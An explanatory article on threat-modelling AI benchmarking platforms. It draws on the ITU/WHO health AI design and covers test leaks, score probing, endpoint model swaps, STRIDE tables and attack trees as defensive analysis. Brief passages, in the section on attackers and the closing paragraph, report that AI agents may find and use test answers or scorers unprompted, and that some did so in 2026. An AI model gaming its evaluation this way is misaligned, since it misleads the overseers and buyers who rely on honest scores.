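# Securing an AI benchmarking platform: leaked tests, altered results and attacks on the connection to the model

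## How a benchmarking platform works and what there is to attack

A benchmarking platform is an organisation, with its computer system, that keeps a test for AI systems, runs it and publishes the scores. Most people who use the scores cannot look inside the products they compare. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays, for example, may have little other evidence. It can rely on a score only if the developer had no access to the test beforehand, the marking worked as intended, and the published score is the one the marking produced. High scores sell products, so somebody will have a reason to break each of these conditions.

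Much of the security on such a platform protects the hidden test set, which consists of the test items, usually with their answers, that the host withholds from developers. A developer who obtained these items could overfit a model to the test, which means tuning it to those particular items so that it does well on them and poorly on new ones. In the crudest case, the model contains a list of the items and their correct answers. A malaria detector built this way would get full marks on the test images but could not detect malaria in new patients.

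Two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO), tried to set up a platform of this sort for health care. They ran a joint Focus Group from July 2018 to 30 September 2023. Its purpose was to establish a standardised way of assessing medical AI, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*. The group described its platform in ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), an advisory technical report numbered DEL07. A long-term body under ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization has since taken over, according to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*. WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies* gives September 2026 as the date of that body's third meeting.

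### One submission from upload to score

Suppose a company has trained a model to find malaria parasites in microscope images and wants a score for it. In the DEL07 design, its engineers begin at the public frontend, a website that lists the current benchmarking tasks. They open an account, sign up for the malaria task and get the documentation, any public example images, and a small imitation of the test machine. The imitation uses the same input and output format as the real machine, so the engineers can fix their mistakes without access to the real test. Then they upload a package over an encrypted connection, containing a program that the platform can start automatically, a list of the operating system and software libraries it needs, and a document about the model.

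The upload goes to the administrative backend, where the platform's staff create tasks and inspect results. The backend has a database for users, tasks, submissions and scores, and a separate data set store for the test images. ITU required encryption and version control for the store and preferred to keep public and private data on physically separate storage. Other components reach the data through a single internal interface that checks their credentials.

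ITU wanted to hide the test images as well as their labels. Some data science contests release the test inputs and withhold only the labels, but a company that has the images can pay doctors to label them and then tune its model to those labels. The images may also be confidential medical data.

The test runs in the execution environment, a pool of servers managed by a scheduling program called the execution manager. When the malaria model reaches the head of the queue, the manager finds a server with room and starts a fresh container or virtual machine on it. It then installs the libraries on the company's list, fetches the private test data, and loads and runs the company's program. The container or virtual machine serves as a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the program can reach. It has no connection to any public network, which the program could use to send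 the test images to the company, or to the other sandboxes, from which it could copy a competitor's model. Inside the sandbox, a small service called a harness gives the program the images and collects its answers.

The scorer runs last, comparing the model's answers with the reference answers to produce a score. In an image test, for example, the harness collects the output of the company's model for each image, and the scorer checks it against a true label that the model never received. ITU assigned scoring to a "strictly separate functionality" that the model being tested "cannot interfere with". The execution manager then passes the score to the backend, where staff can combine results into tables or rankings.

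That separation is weaker than the emphatic wording suggests. The sandbox runs the company's program, but ITU also has it complete "the calculation of the benchmarking metrics" before it reports to the manager. If the scorer and the true labels are on the same virtual machine as the program under test, only the permissions inside that machine keep them apart. The design also includes no procedure for getting software libraries into the sandbox safely. The manager has to install packages there that participants have picked from public collections, even though the sandbox must have no public network access.

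### Three ways to bring the model and the test together

The malaria company has handed its model to the host. ITU calls this validation in a closed environment, and it protects the test items better than sending them to developers would. The host holds the items and the model, the developer gets back a score, and the host can use the same items again next year. But the developer has to trust the host to guard a trade secret. An intruder or a bribed employee would find the test, the answers and every competitor's model in one place.

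Each score also leaks a little information about the test. Developers who can submit as often as they like can see which adjustments raise their score, and use this to tune a model to test items they have never seen. This is called leaderboard probing. ITU addressed it by letting administrators limit the number of submissions for each task.

Some companies will not hand over a model at all. The Focus Group's topic group on symptom checkers, apps that ask people about their complaints and suggest likely illnesses, had 22 member companies at the end. The group explained in ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023), or DEL10.14, that the companies' products contained too much intellectual property, and their production systems were too complicated, to pack into a container and send off.

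Such companies can use validation via interface, in which the model stays on the developer's computers. The platform sends test items over the internet to an endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests, and the answers come back the same way. This link is called the evaluation connection. The developer keeps its trade secret, but every test item arrives on a machine that the developer controls.

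That is why ITU required new test data for every run of this kind. A developer can save the items as they arrive, have people label them, and retrain the model on them before the next benchmark. Even unlabelled items show the developer what sort of cases the host uses and in what proportions. The symptom group concluded that a host must treat its cases as public from the moment it tests the first AI on them. Replacing the cases is expensive because doctors have to write and check each new one. ITU's one suggestion for cutting the cost was to generate synthetic data that would "hopefully" still be realistic.

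Fresh data alone do not solve the problem. If a company enters model A in a benchmark on Monday and model B on Friday, the items A received could be built into B by then, making B's high score meaningless. ITU therefore added a rule that all competing models must take the test at the same time. If the platform sends items one after another in random order, A may still receive an item before B does, so each competitor may enter only one model at a time. The symptom group planned to send each case to all the AIs in parallel with a short timeout, so that none would have time to pass it to another. These measures do not stop a company from registering its second model through a friendly firm and waiting for the next round with the same cases.

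The host has to trust the developer about what is answering at the endpoint, a danger that ITU's discussion of the interface leaves out. The developer could connect a bigger model than the one it sells, or have a doctor answer instead. A short timeout makes it unlikely that a doctor is answering, but it doesn't stop the developer from using a bigger model.

In the federated design, the organiser sends the trained model to each hospital that holds test data. The hospital runs it on local cases with a standard procedure and sends back only the results. MedPerf, an open platform for medical AI, works along these lines. Patient records stay at the hospital, which lowers the risk in transfer and means the hospital doesn't have to prepare data for shipment.

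The risk shifts to the model, which somebody at the hospital might copy. They might also extract traces of its training data, or feed it many inputs and train a substitute on the outputs. A data provider with a competing product could make a rival's model fail by adding noise to the test images that is too faint to notice. ITU proposed shipping the model in a container or in compiled form, closing every network port, and counting each access to the model. Hospitals would run only containers whose version or hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) matches an entry in a safe registry. The organiser also has to be sure that all models processed exactly the same data, which is harder when the data sit in several hospitals and the organiser has no access to any of them than when everything is in a single data store.

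### What an attacker could want, and who it might be

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Benchmarking for Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Raisaro and Hubaux, 2018), presented at an ITU/WHO workshop in New York in November 2018, lists two aims of a malicious adversary, which are to steal data for an unfair advantage and to tamper with the evaluation protocol. Nearly everything of value that a platform holds can be copied or altered, and these are different attacks.

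| Asset | What copying it achieves | What altering it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A developer can have experts label them and train on them | Some models find the test harder than others do |
| Answers | A developer can build a model that repeats them | Correct models lose marks |
| Submitted models | A rival gets the product or a working imitation | The score belongs to something other than the submission |
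| Scorer | A developer learns which mistakes cost nothing | Any score becomes possible |
| Logs | Test content or participants' identities may come out | Traces of other attacks disappear |
| Published scores | Little, unless they are still confidential | Buyers and regulators act on a false ranking |

Theft is probably the harder of the two to notice, because a platform whose test set has leaked still produces correct scores for every honest participant.

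Most of ITU's precautions concern the developer of the system under test, which is the model, or the model with its tools and settings, that the platform measures. Developers don't need to break in, because they have an account and the platform runs their software on its own servers. The host can't easily inspect that software. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) assumes black-box testing, which looks only at outputs, because the algorithm may be a company secret or too complex for anyone to interpret. The software could therefore contain a list of stored answers for a long time without anyone noticing.

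A rival wants to lower a competitor's score or steal its model. The risk grows when rivals also supply the test data, and ITU's *Data handling* (2023) describes the dilemma this creates. If a company is tested on cases it donated, the result is invalid because it already knows the answers. If the host bars donors from the benchmark, it will get far fewer donations. If the host tests each company only on cases from the others, every company has a motive to donate the worst material it can find, such as poor images with wrong labels. ITU made no recommendation and left the decision to the people in charge of each medical topic.

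Insiders include the host's staff, the doctors who write the cases and the experts who help design the benchmark. The symptom group acknowledged that much of the knowledge of how to test symptom checkers lay inside the companies that make them. It decided that those companies were not neutral and must not help run any real benchmark, and that the doctors should have no connection with any participant.

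Outsiders with no interest in the benchmark may still want its data. Medical test data can be patient records, which are a target for thieves. Raisaro and Hubaux cited a US government register with about five declared breaches a week, each affecting 500 people or more.

The AI being tested can also cheat. The submissions that ITU had in mind take in an image or a list of symptoms and return a label, and they cheat only if their developers make them. But an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools to finish a task, can come across the answers or the scorer while working and use them without being told to.

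### Before, during and after the run

The attacks also differ by when they happen, and a safeguard that works at one stage may do nothing at the next.

Before a run, the host collects cases, has doctors label them, stores them and registers the participants. An attacker at this stage wants to see the cases early or insert bad ones. ITU recommended digital signatures and checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it no longer matches if someone changes the file. The host should encrypt data in transit and in storage, and hold new cases in a temporary location until someone has checked their quality. A checksum can reveal that a case was changed after it was sent, but it can't show whether the donor labelled it honestly.

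During the run, the platform has to decrypt the test data to use them. ITU called this a "critical phase" in which the data must stay secret, but gave no further detail. Encryption in storage no longer helps, so secrecy depends on the isolation of the sandbox and the separation of the scorer or, when the model runs elsewhere, on timing. In 2018, Raisaro and Hubaux had proposed using homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on data without decrypting them. Several servers would share the key, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them to get it, and a shared ledger would keep a permanent record of every action. Their next steps were a feasibility study and a first proof of concept. The DEL07 platform design of 2023 includes neither the encryption scheme nor the ledger.

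After the run the host publishes scores, which contain information about the hidden items. ITU wanted organisers to test their metrics for vulnerability to probing. Somebody could also change a result in the database or on the website. To guard against this, ITU wanted encrypted audit logs of every viewing, copy, printout and modification of the undisclosed data. It also wanted the host to keep old test data so that it could retest models if a new benchmark came along. In a closed environment, the data therefore has to stay secret after the run, and the backups need as much protection as the live system. With an interface, little is left to protect by then, since each participant has received the items.

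### What the symptom group built

The symptom group wrote working software. Its goal was a first real test of commercial products, which it called "minimal viable benchmarking". It called the practice versions leading up to that test "minimal minimal viable benchmarking", and had not got beyond them when the Focus Group closed in 2023.

The first version followed a workshop in London in July 2019. Doctors drew up a tiny model of medicine with 11 abdominal conditions, 10 symptoms and one risk factor, and a program generated artificial patients from it. The companies connected "toy AIs", simple programs unrelated to their products. Babylon Health, one of the companies, hosted the platform. According to ITU, the system stored data sets and results with no further protection against loss or manipulation, and its web pages had no password, so anyone could look at the results. But only Babylon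 had access to the stored list of endpoints.

The next generation was a complete rewrite, which Ada Health, also a participant, hosted on a rented cloud server. It was more open to attack in one respect, because developers could now register their own AIs through the website and the site had no authentication. Any developer could change the endpoints of all the others. On a real benchmark, a developer could use this to ruin a competitor's results by pointing its entry at a dead address or a bad model. The platform would then record a string of errors or a bad score, even though the scorer was working correctly. Visitors could also preview and download the complete case sets, including the correct conditions.

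For the last version, the group moved to a common platform that the Focus Group's Open Code Initiative had developed. The group declared security out of scope for its own part and left the benchmarking system to the Initiative. The topic's coordinator ran a script that sent the cases to the AIs and saved their replies, uploaded the replies by hand, and copied the results off the leaderboard screen. At each step, one person could change a number, by accident or on purpose.

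Nobody attacked that round, but its scoring still had problems. On 100 artificial cases, the first version of Ada's toy AI put the right condition at the top of its list 77% of the time. The group had expected it to lead, because it drew on the same published model of medicine that had generated the cases. A program that guessed at random got only 4% right, which is too low for a choice among ten or so conditions, and the group noted that there might be an error in the metric. Another metric failed to run on the common platform, and the group never found out why. Faults like these can make it hard to notice that an attacker has tampered with a scorer.

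DEL10.14 states more than once that the group did not consider security because the data were artificial and the AIs were toys, so it would be unfair to call these gaps negligence. It also names authentication, user rights and roles as important steps towards a real benchmark. But we can learn almost nothing from the group's trials about whether the safeguards in DEL07 would hold. The trials also used the interface design, while DEL07's detailed requirements are for the closed environment.

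### What the specification leaves open

DEL07 says that a platform's host must protect test data and models with "the highest possible security standards", keep its software up to date and test it automatically for vulnerabilities. It also says that a trusted third party should run the platform, preferably in a private data centre, although ITU accepted that a public cloud would be cheaper and less work.

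The design includes much less on how anyone would check whether these things are true. Automatic vulnerability tests find known flaws in servers, but they would not reveal that a doctor had photographed the test cases. ITU did not ask for a deliberately hostile submission that tries to read the labels or reach the network, which would at least have tested the sandbox and the scorer. The developer cannot check that the host ran the right model on the right data, and the public cannot check a published score, so both have to assume that the platform can be trusted. There is also no rule for what happens to a test set, or to scores already published, once someone discovers a leak.

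The companion document on data handling goes somewhat further, calling for yearly audits by accredited auditors, regular log reviews and periodic risk assessments. These measures are sensible but fairly general. They would lead an auditor to check whether logs exist, but the document doesn't explain how to recognise an attack on a scorer in them.

Part of the gap may come from the lack of a separate volume, "Assessment platform", which ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) lists among those that the Focus Group planned but did not approve for publication. The platform itself is public only as what ITU calls an open-code "Proof of Concept".

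ITU also never ranked the dangers. A small team with money for two safeguards cannot tell from DEL07 whether to spend it on the sandbox, the scorer or the login page. Teams can make that choice with a threat model, a structured account of what a platform protects, from whom, how an attack could happen and what the defenders do about it. They often build one using the STRIDE checklist or attack trees. The symptom group listed "risk/threat modelling" for all components among the work it left to its successors.

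## Building a threat model for the platform

Threat modelling usually means answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? Shostack (2024) says in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that most modern work in the field follows them. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, Shostack and 14 other practitioners set a slightly lower standard in the last question, which asks only for a "good enough" job.

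Suppose a host wants to run the first real benchmark of symptom checkers on the interface version of the ITU platform, where the products stay on their developers' computers. The host's team is small and has money for two safeguards.

### Drawing the platform

The team starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows where data are stored, where they travel and which programs handle them. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues about Microsoft's practice, uses a circle for a running program, two parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a data flow and a rectangle for an interactor, meaning a person or outside system that supplies or uses the data. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, which Microsoft's *threat modeling once again* defines as any place where one component does not trust the component on the other side.

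ITU specified components in detail only for the closed version, so the team has to take the test store, the results database and the separate scorer from that specification.

In the finished diagram, doctors write cases and send them to the test store with the correct diagnoses. On the day of the benchmark, the harness reads the cases without the diagnoses and sends each one over the evaluation connection to every participant's endpoint. The harness gets the endpoint addresses from a list that participants fill in when they register. It passes the replies to the scorer, which fetches the correct diagnoses from the test store, compares them with the replies and writes a score to the results database. The website reads the database and shows the ranking to the public.

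Dotted lines separate the host from the participants, the doctors and the website's readers. The team draws another line inside the host, between the harness, which has to accept whatever the participants send back, and the scorer and test store, which hold the answers.

Two of the rules Hernan and colleagues give for checking diagrams change the platform's diagram. Every data store needs somebody to write to it and somebody to read from it, and a program has to carry the data between the person and the disk. A diagram of the software alone would omit people such as the coordinator who moved the symptom group's results by hand. The team should add a rectangle for the staff and connect it to each store they can edit.

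The other rule is to draw everything beyond a trust boundary as a plain rectangle, because attackers can ignore the host's protocols. The host knows only that something at the far end of the evaluation connection returns diagnoses from a certain address. If the team labels that rectangle "Company A's product", as would be natural, it has assumed that the company's symptom checker is sending the diagnoses, and it will probably never ask what happens if something else is.

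### What can go wrong

For the second question the team needs a way to search the diagram that does not depend on what people happen to remember. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed for all Microsoft products. Its letters stand for six threats:

- Spoofing is pretending to be another user or machine.
- Tampering is changing data without permission.
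- Repudiation is doing something and then being able to deny it.
- Information disclosure is letting data reach people who should not see them.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one should not have.

Hernan and colleagues match the threats to the symbols in the diagram. A running program is open to all six threats. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. Applying this to the test store, the evaluation connection, the participant at its far end, the scorer and the results database gives 17 combinations of component and threat to check. The table omits two, denial of service against the scorer and against the results database, because the host can run the scorer again or restore the database from a backup.

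| Element | Threat | What could happen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test store | Tampering | An employee changes some reference diagnoses so that a company's correct answers lose marks | A second doctor approves every change |
| Test store | Information disclosure | An employee sells the cases before the benchmark | Only the harness and scorer can read whole case sets, and every export triggers an alert |
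| Test store | Denial of service | Somebody deletes the cases the night before | Encrypted backup on a separate machine |
| Evaluation connection | Spoofing | A bigger model than the one on sale answers at the endpoint | The host compares the answers with those of the product on sale |
| Evaluation connection | Tampering | An intruder on the network alters a company's replies | Encrypted connection with a check of both sides' certificates |
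| Evaluation connection | Repudiation | A company with a poor score denies having sent some of the answers | Each company signs its replies |
| Evaluation connection | Information disclosure | A developer saves the cases as they arrive | New cases for every round, and all products tested at once |
| Evaluation connection | Denial of service | A competitor floods an endpoint so that its replies come too late | Secret endpoint addresses, and a new round with new cases if many replies time out |
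| Scorer | Spoofing | A program posing as the harness submits false answers | The scorer accepts input only with the harness's credentials |
| Scorer | Tampering | An employee edits the scoring program so that one company's near misses count as correct | A colleague reviews every change, and a second copy recomputes the scores |
| Scorer | Repudiation | An employee reruns the scoring with other settings until a favoured company leads, and denies it | Personal accounts and a log of every run |
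| Scorer | Information disclosure | An error message sent to a participant contains the right diagnosis | Participants see only fixed error codes |
| Scorer | Elevation of privilege | A reply contains text that the scorer runs as a command | The scorer accepts only diagnosis codes from a fixed list |
| Results database | Tampering | An administrator raises a score before publication | The scorer signs each result, and the website checks the signature |
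| Results database | Information disclosure | A company reads its competitors' unpublished scores | Each participant can open only its own results |

A team that had filled in such a table for the endpoint list would have noticed that any developer on the symptom group's site could redirect everyone else's entry. The team might have disagreed about whether to label this tampering or denial of service, since the developer tampers with the list to deny a competitor the service. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that the categories overlap a great deal and are not a rigorous classification. This does little harm as long as the team records the threat. The label mainly helps the team choose a control, because each category of threat violates one property of a secure system. Tampering violates integrity, for example, so the team looks for signatures and checksums.

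Encryption doesn't address the disclosure threat on the evaluation connection, because the developer receives the cases and has to decrypt them before the product can answer. It does stop outsiders from reading them in transit. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an evaluator who tests a language model through its owner's interface likewise shows the owner every test question in plain text. Under ITU's rule of fresh cases, the developer still sees the cases, but saved copies are of little use afterwards.

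A control can also create a false sense of safety. Hernan and colleagues worked through a fictional system that collects sales figures, and noted that somebody could alter, read or block the figures on their way to the server. They noticed a simpler attack, sending a genuine message twice, only because they used a prepared list of questions about data flows. Unless the system prevented it, a salesperson could submit the same figures again to win a trip to Hawaii. The signed results in the table can be attacked the same way. An administrator could take a product's excellent result from last year, signature included, and file it as this year's. To prevent this, the scorer has to sign the round and the product version along with the result, and the website has to check them.

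The arrow from the scorer to the results database lies entirely inside the host. Hernan and colleagues write that a strict theorist might ignore such a flow because the parts on both sides trust each other, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. As a compromise, they examine these flows but spend less time on them than on flows that cross a boundary. The team should at least check whether the database is on the host's own machine, because if the team rents one from a cloud company, the arrow crosses a boundary.

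A complete table would still not prove the platform secure, because some weaknesses appear only when parts work together. For example, the website might show participants which of their answers were right, to help them find mistakes in their products, while the test store keeps the same cases for several rounds to save money. Each decision can look reasonable to the person responsible for that component, but together they let a developer collect the answers to the next test.

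### Finding the cheapest attack

The table has 15 threats and the team can pay for two safeguards, so the third question is mostly about which threats to address first. Attack trees can help with this. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. Some branches are alternatives, and an attacker will pick the cheapest. Others are steps that the attacker has to complete together, so their costs add up. The team can work out the cost of reaching the goal by starting with the costs at the bottom of the tree and working up.

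Take as the goal an undeserved high score, and suppose there are four ways to get one. A developer could bribe an insider, probe the returned scores for hints about the hidden answers, or swap the model at the endpoint for a better one. It could also break into the results database, but then it has to alter the entry and evade the audit. The costs here are invented, in dollars:

cheapest path = min(50,000; 2,000; 500; 20,000 + 10,000) = 500

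The swap is the cheapest path, so the first safeguard should check what is answering at the endpoint. If this check raises the cost of a successful swap to 40,000, probing becomes the cheapest path at 2,000, and the second safeguard should address it. If a strict limit on submissions then raised the cost of probing to 60,000, breaking into the database would become the cheapest path.

| Path to an undeserved high score | No safeguard | With a check on the endpoint | With a limit on submissions as well |
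|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe an insider | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Probe the returned scores | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Swap the model at the endpoint | 500 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Alter the database and evade its audit | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Cheapest path | 500 | 2,000 | 30,000 |

The probing branch rests on the assumption that the host breaks ITU's rule and reuses its cases because new ones are too expensive. If every round used new cases, hints about the old answers would be nearly useless.

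The check on the endpoint made swapping 80 times as expensive but reaching the goal only four times as expensive. A much weaker check that raised the cost of swapping to 2,000 would have protected the platform equally well until somebody also made probing harder. The same thing happens in Schneier's own example of a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays this person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

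People worried about the length of the keys in the email encryption program PGP, but Schneier's attack tree showed that an attacker could read someone's mail far more easily by recording the keystrokes on the victim's computer. A benchmark host could make a similar mistake by buying stronger encryption for its connection to the model when the developer owns the other end.

The numbers also depend on who is attacking. An established company may refuse to bribe anyone or break into a database, since both are crimes, but might not consider probing wrong. For such a company, only two branches of the tree remain, and with both safeguards in place the cheaper one costs 40,000. An outsider who does not control an endpoint cannot swap the model behind it. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book about Linux servers, adds that costs look very different if attackers have the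 skills themselves and don't need to hire anyone, and that hours may then be a better unit than dollars. A developer with a larger model already running could probably make the swap in minutes. It makes sense to use the same tree but estimate the costs separately for a participating company, an employee and an outsider.

An attack tree measures an attack's cost to the attacker but not the harm it does to others. Faking a minor product's score and stealing real patient records might each cost an attacker $2,000, but the theft is much worse. The usual approach is to multiply each attack's estimated likelihood by its estimated damage and deal with the highest results first. When estimating damage, a host that holds real patients' data has to count harm to people who never took part in the benchmark.

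### What the other catalogues add

STRIDE was designed for software security and covers privacy only as information disclosure. LINDDUN, a framework from KU Leuven, covers privacy more fully. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists LINDDUN's seven threats as linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance, and says that most companies think only of data disclosure and non-compliance.

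The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried the method on a laboratory that sequences genomes. NIST's *Question 2* goes through nine data flows one at a time. In the first, a clerk hands a biological sample to a technician. If people know which disease the technician is working on, the delivery alone links the donor to that disease. Seven of the nine flows had a linking threat of this kind. NIST then wrote attack scenarios for the whole system and kept only those that matched a threat found in the flows, to make sure each was conceivable and practical.

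The same could happen on a benchmarking platform. If a hospital donates real records for a benchmark on HIV, anyone who finds out whose records were included learns their diagnosis without opening a file. Encrypting the records would not prevent this, because a list of the patients whose records were delivered would be enough to reveal it.

LINDDUN can also conflict with STRIDE. STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat, so the host wants a log that proves which doctor wrote which case. But LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat, because people may have good reason to deny something. For example, a doctor whose case made a powerful company's product look bad might not want anyone to be able to prove who wrote it. The host could store the names separately from the rest of the log and open them only for an investigation.

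Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, found some drawbacks in using LINDDUN to comply with European data protection law and has proposed its own variant. It also points out that a threat model does not replace a legal impact assessment. If doctors invent a benchmark's cases, a leak would ruin the test without putting any patient's privacy at stake, and LINDDUN would offer the benchmark's host almost no help against it.

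MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against machine-learning systems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes four main groups of these methods: poisoning the training data, crafting inputs that a model misclassifies, copying a model by querying it many times, and finding out what data its developers trained it on. Copying is relevant to the interface version, where the host sends every product a large number of cases and keeps the answers. An employee could use those answers to train an imitation. The team's table omits this threat because everyone was thinking about cheating by the participants.

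ATLAS is less useful against that cheating. In the attacks that Foundjem and colleagues describe, someone harms a model or steals from it, and the model's owner is the victim. On a benchmarking platform the owner is the main suspect, and a model that has memorised the test is working as its owner wants. ATLAS is also incomplete for attacks against owners. Of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They list several that ATLAS did not cover at the time, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces.

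*Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, counts test data among the things to protect. It recommends keeping the data in a separate area with restricted access, computing a hash for each entry, and watching for changes at odd times, such as outside office hours. It also warns about data sets that consist of links. LAION-400M, a large collection of images for training, contains web addresses, and the image at an address can change or disappear after the collection is finished. A host that stores links to its test images has the same problem, and hashes would at least reveal such changes.

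OWASP wrote this advice for organisations that build AI systems. In those organisations, the developer owns and defends the test data, and a leak is harmful because the data may contain company secrets or personal details. A benchmark host can adopt most of the controls, but it also has to keep the test hidden from the developer, a requirement that would make no sense inside a single company.

### Scoring benchmarks by the ways they fail

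A benchmark can mislead people without an attacker, for example through a metric error like the one the symptom group suspected. A team working through STRIDE could easily miss such an error, since nobody would gain from it.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, start from the person who relies on a score. They adapted NIST's procedure for managing security risks but replaced "threats" with "failure modes", because a threat implies that someone is causing it. A failure mode is any way in which a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a real decision. They reviewed the public documents of 26 benchmarks for language models and collected 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are measures that make a failure less likely or less harmful. This work resulted in BenchRisk, a score for benchmarks.

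Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and each mitigation reduces likelihood, severity or both by a fixed fraction. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, one failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts such runs, and McGregor and colleagues judged that this cuts the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode.

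The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 in each of five areas. Comprehensiveness covers how fully the benchmark represents its intended use, and intelligibility covers whether users understand the results. Consistency deals with random errors, and correctness with systematic ones. Longevity, the area closest to the security of a hidden test set, covers whether the benchmark stays useful over time. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored 28 or lower, and six of them scored zero.

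McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the goals of the people who made the benchmarks. Most were academics, whose conferences encourage them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work, so they weren't trying to keep their tests secret. The result should still worry anyone who uses these benchmarks to choose a product, and McGregor and colleagues suggest more confidentiality as a remedy. It is less clear that benchmarks with high longevity scores stay useful for longer. McGregor and colleagues compared how fast models had improved on seven benchmarks and found slower progress on the private ARC-AGI test, but they admit that seven is too few to support a conclusion.

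AILuminate also came first overall, with an average of 74 against 61 for the private ARC-AGI. Some caution is in order because people who had worked on AILuminate helped to create BenchRisk, and much of the list of failures grew out of that benchmark and its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they examined early, though the predecessor, which they examined first, averaged only 41.

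For a host worried about attackers, the bigger weakness is that BenchRisk relies on what benchmark organisations report about themselves, and its maintainers do not ask for evidence. An organisation whose employee is selling the test could truthfully answer that it has never released it. BenchRisk's arithmetic can also somewhat overstate the benefit of combining mitigations. Two mitigations that each halve a likelihood reduce it to a quarter, which is right only if they fail independently. If one administrator can switch off both the submission limit and the log, the second safeguard adds little against that administrator.

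BenchRisk is probably most useful as a list for the team to read after finishing its own table. One entry describes developers who build the benchmark's scorer into their product. AILuminate uses a language model to judge whether answers are safe. A developer with a copy of that judge could use it to check every answer, withhold the ones it marks as unsafe, and get a perfect score. AILuminate therefore keeps its judge private. The host's table has a row for leaks from the scorer, but that row covers only the diagnoses in error messages.

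### Judging the result

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Hernan and colleagues wrote that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. In practice the result depends heavily on the analyst's experience and expertise, as Wuyts, Sion and colleagues observe about privacy threats in *Knowledge is Power*. Schneier advises giving the attack tree to somebody else to add what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

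The tree for the undeserved score is missing an important branch. If the host reuses its cases, as assumed in the tree, a developer can save them in one round, pay doctors to label them and enter again, without any probing. At $10 a case, labelling a hundred cases would cost $1,000. A limit on submissions does not prevent this, so the cheapest path after both safeguards costs $1,000, not the $30,000 shown in the tree. Had the team seen this branch, it would have spent the money for the second safeguard on new cases, which defeat both probing and labelling.

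A symptom-checker company would probably have spotted the missing branch at once. The Manifesto recommends a team with varied viewpoints, but the symptom group had barred these companies from helping to run a real benchmark. A host could compromise by letting them criticise the threat model without showing them any cases. The companies would have an interest in pointing out how their competitors might cheat.

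Estimates of likelihood and severity are no more reliable than the lists. Five of BenchRisk's creators separately checked BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, against all 196 mitigations. They only had to decide whether each mitigation was in place, but all five agreed on only 117. Their overall agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The severity and likelihood scores are also expert judgements, and nobody has checked them against a record of how often benchmarks fail.

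The severity score for a threat can also change with the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) uses a standard scale for software flaws to rate an attack that wastes a language model's computing time. The rating was higher when the attacker needed no privileges than when the attacker needed high privileges. A host that copies a severity score from a published list should therefore check what access the attacker was assumed to have, since the host's own participants have accounts from the start.

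The team can at least test how much its decision in the invented tree depends on the estimates. The swap remains the cheapest of the four paths unless its true cost is more than four times the estimate or probing costs less than a quarter of what the team thought. The first decision is therefore fairly safe even if the estimates are poor. If two branches had come out at 2,000 and 2,500, their order would have meant nothing, and the team should have looked for a safeguard that covers both.

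The team can also attack its own platform, for example by registering a fictitious company, swapping the model behind the endpoint halfway through a practice round, and seeing whether anyone notices. Such a trial replaces one guess in the tree with an observation. It cannot reveal a branch that nobody thought of, but reports of attacks on other benchmarks might. For example, BenchRisk already had an entry for benchmarks that developers can run an unlimited number of times, but the private ARC-AGI test limited runs. Four years of competitions still added up to about 10,000 runs, and the organisers now suspect that this was enough to overfit the test. McGregor and colleagues responded by proposing a new failure mode.

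For a long time, threat models left out an AI system that attacks the platform during its own test without being told to. AI agents did this in July 2026. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote about intruders, dishonest users, rogue administrators, and Trojans and viruses, which do what a person designed them to do. Later adaptations to AI have tended to treat the model as a victim. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), for example, elevation of privilege means jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

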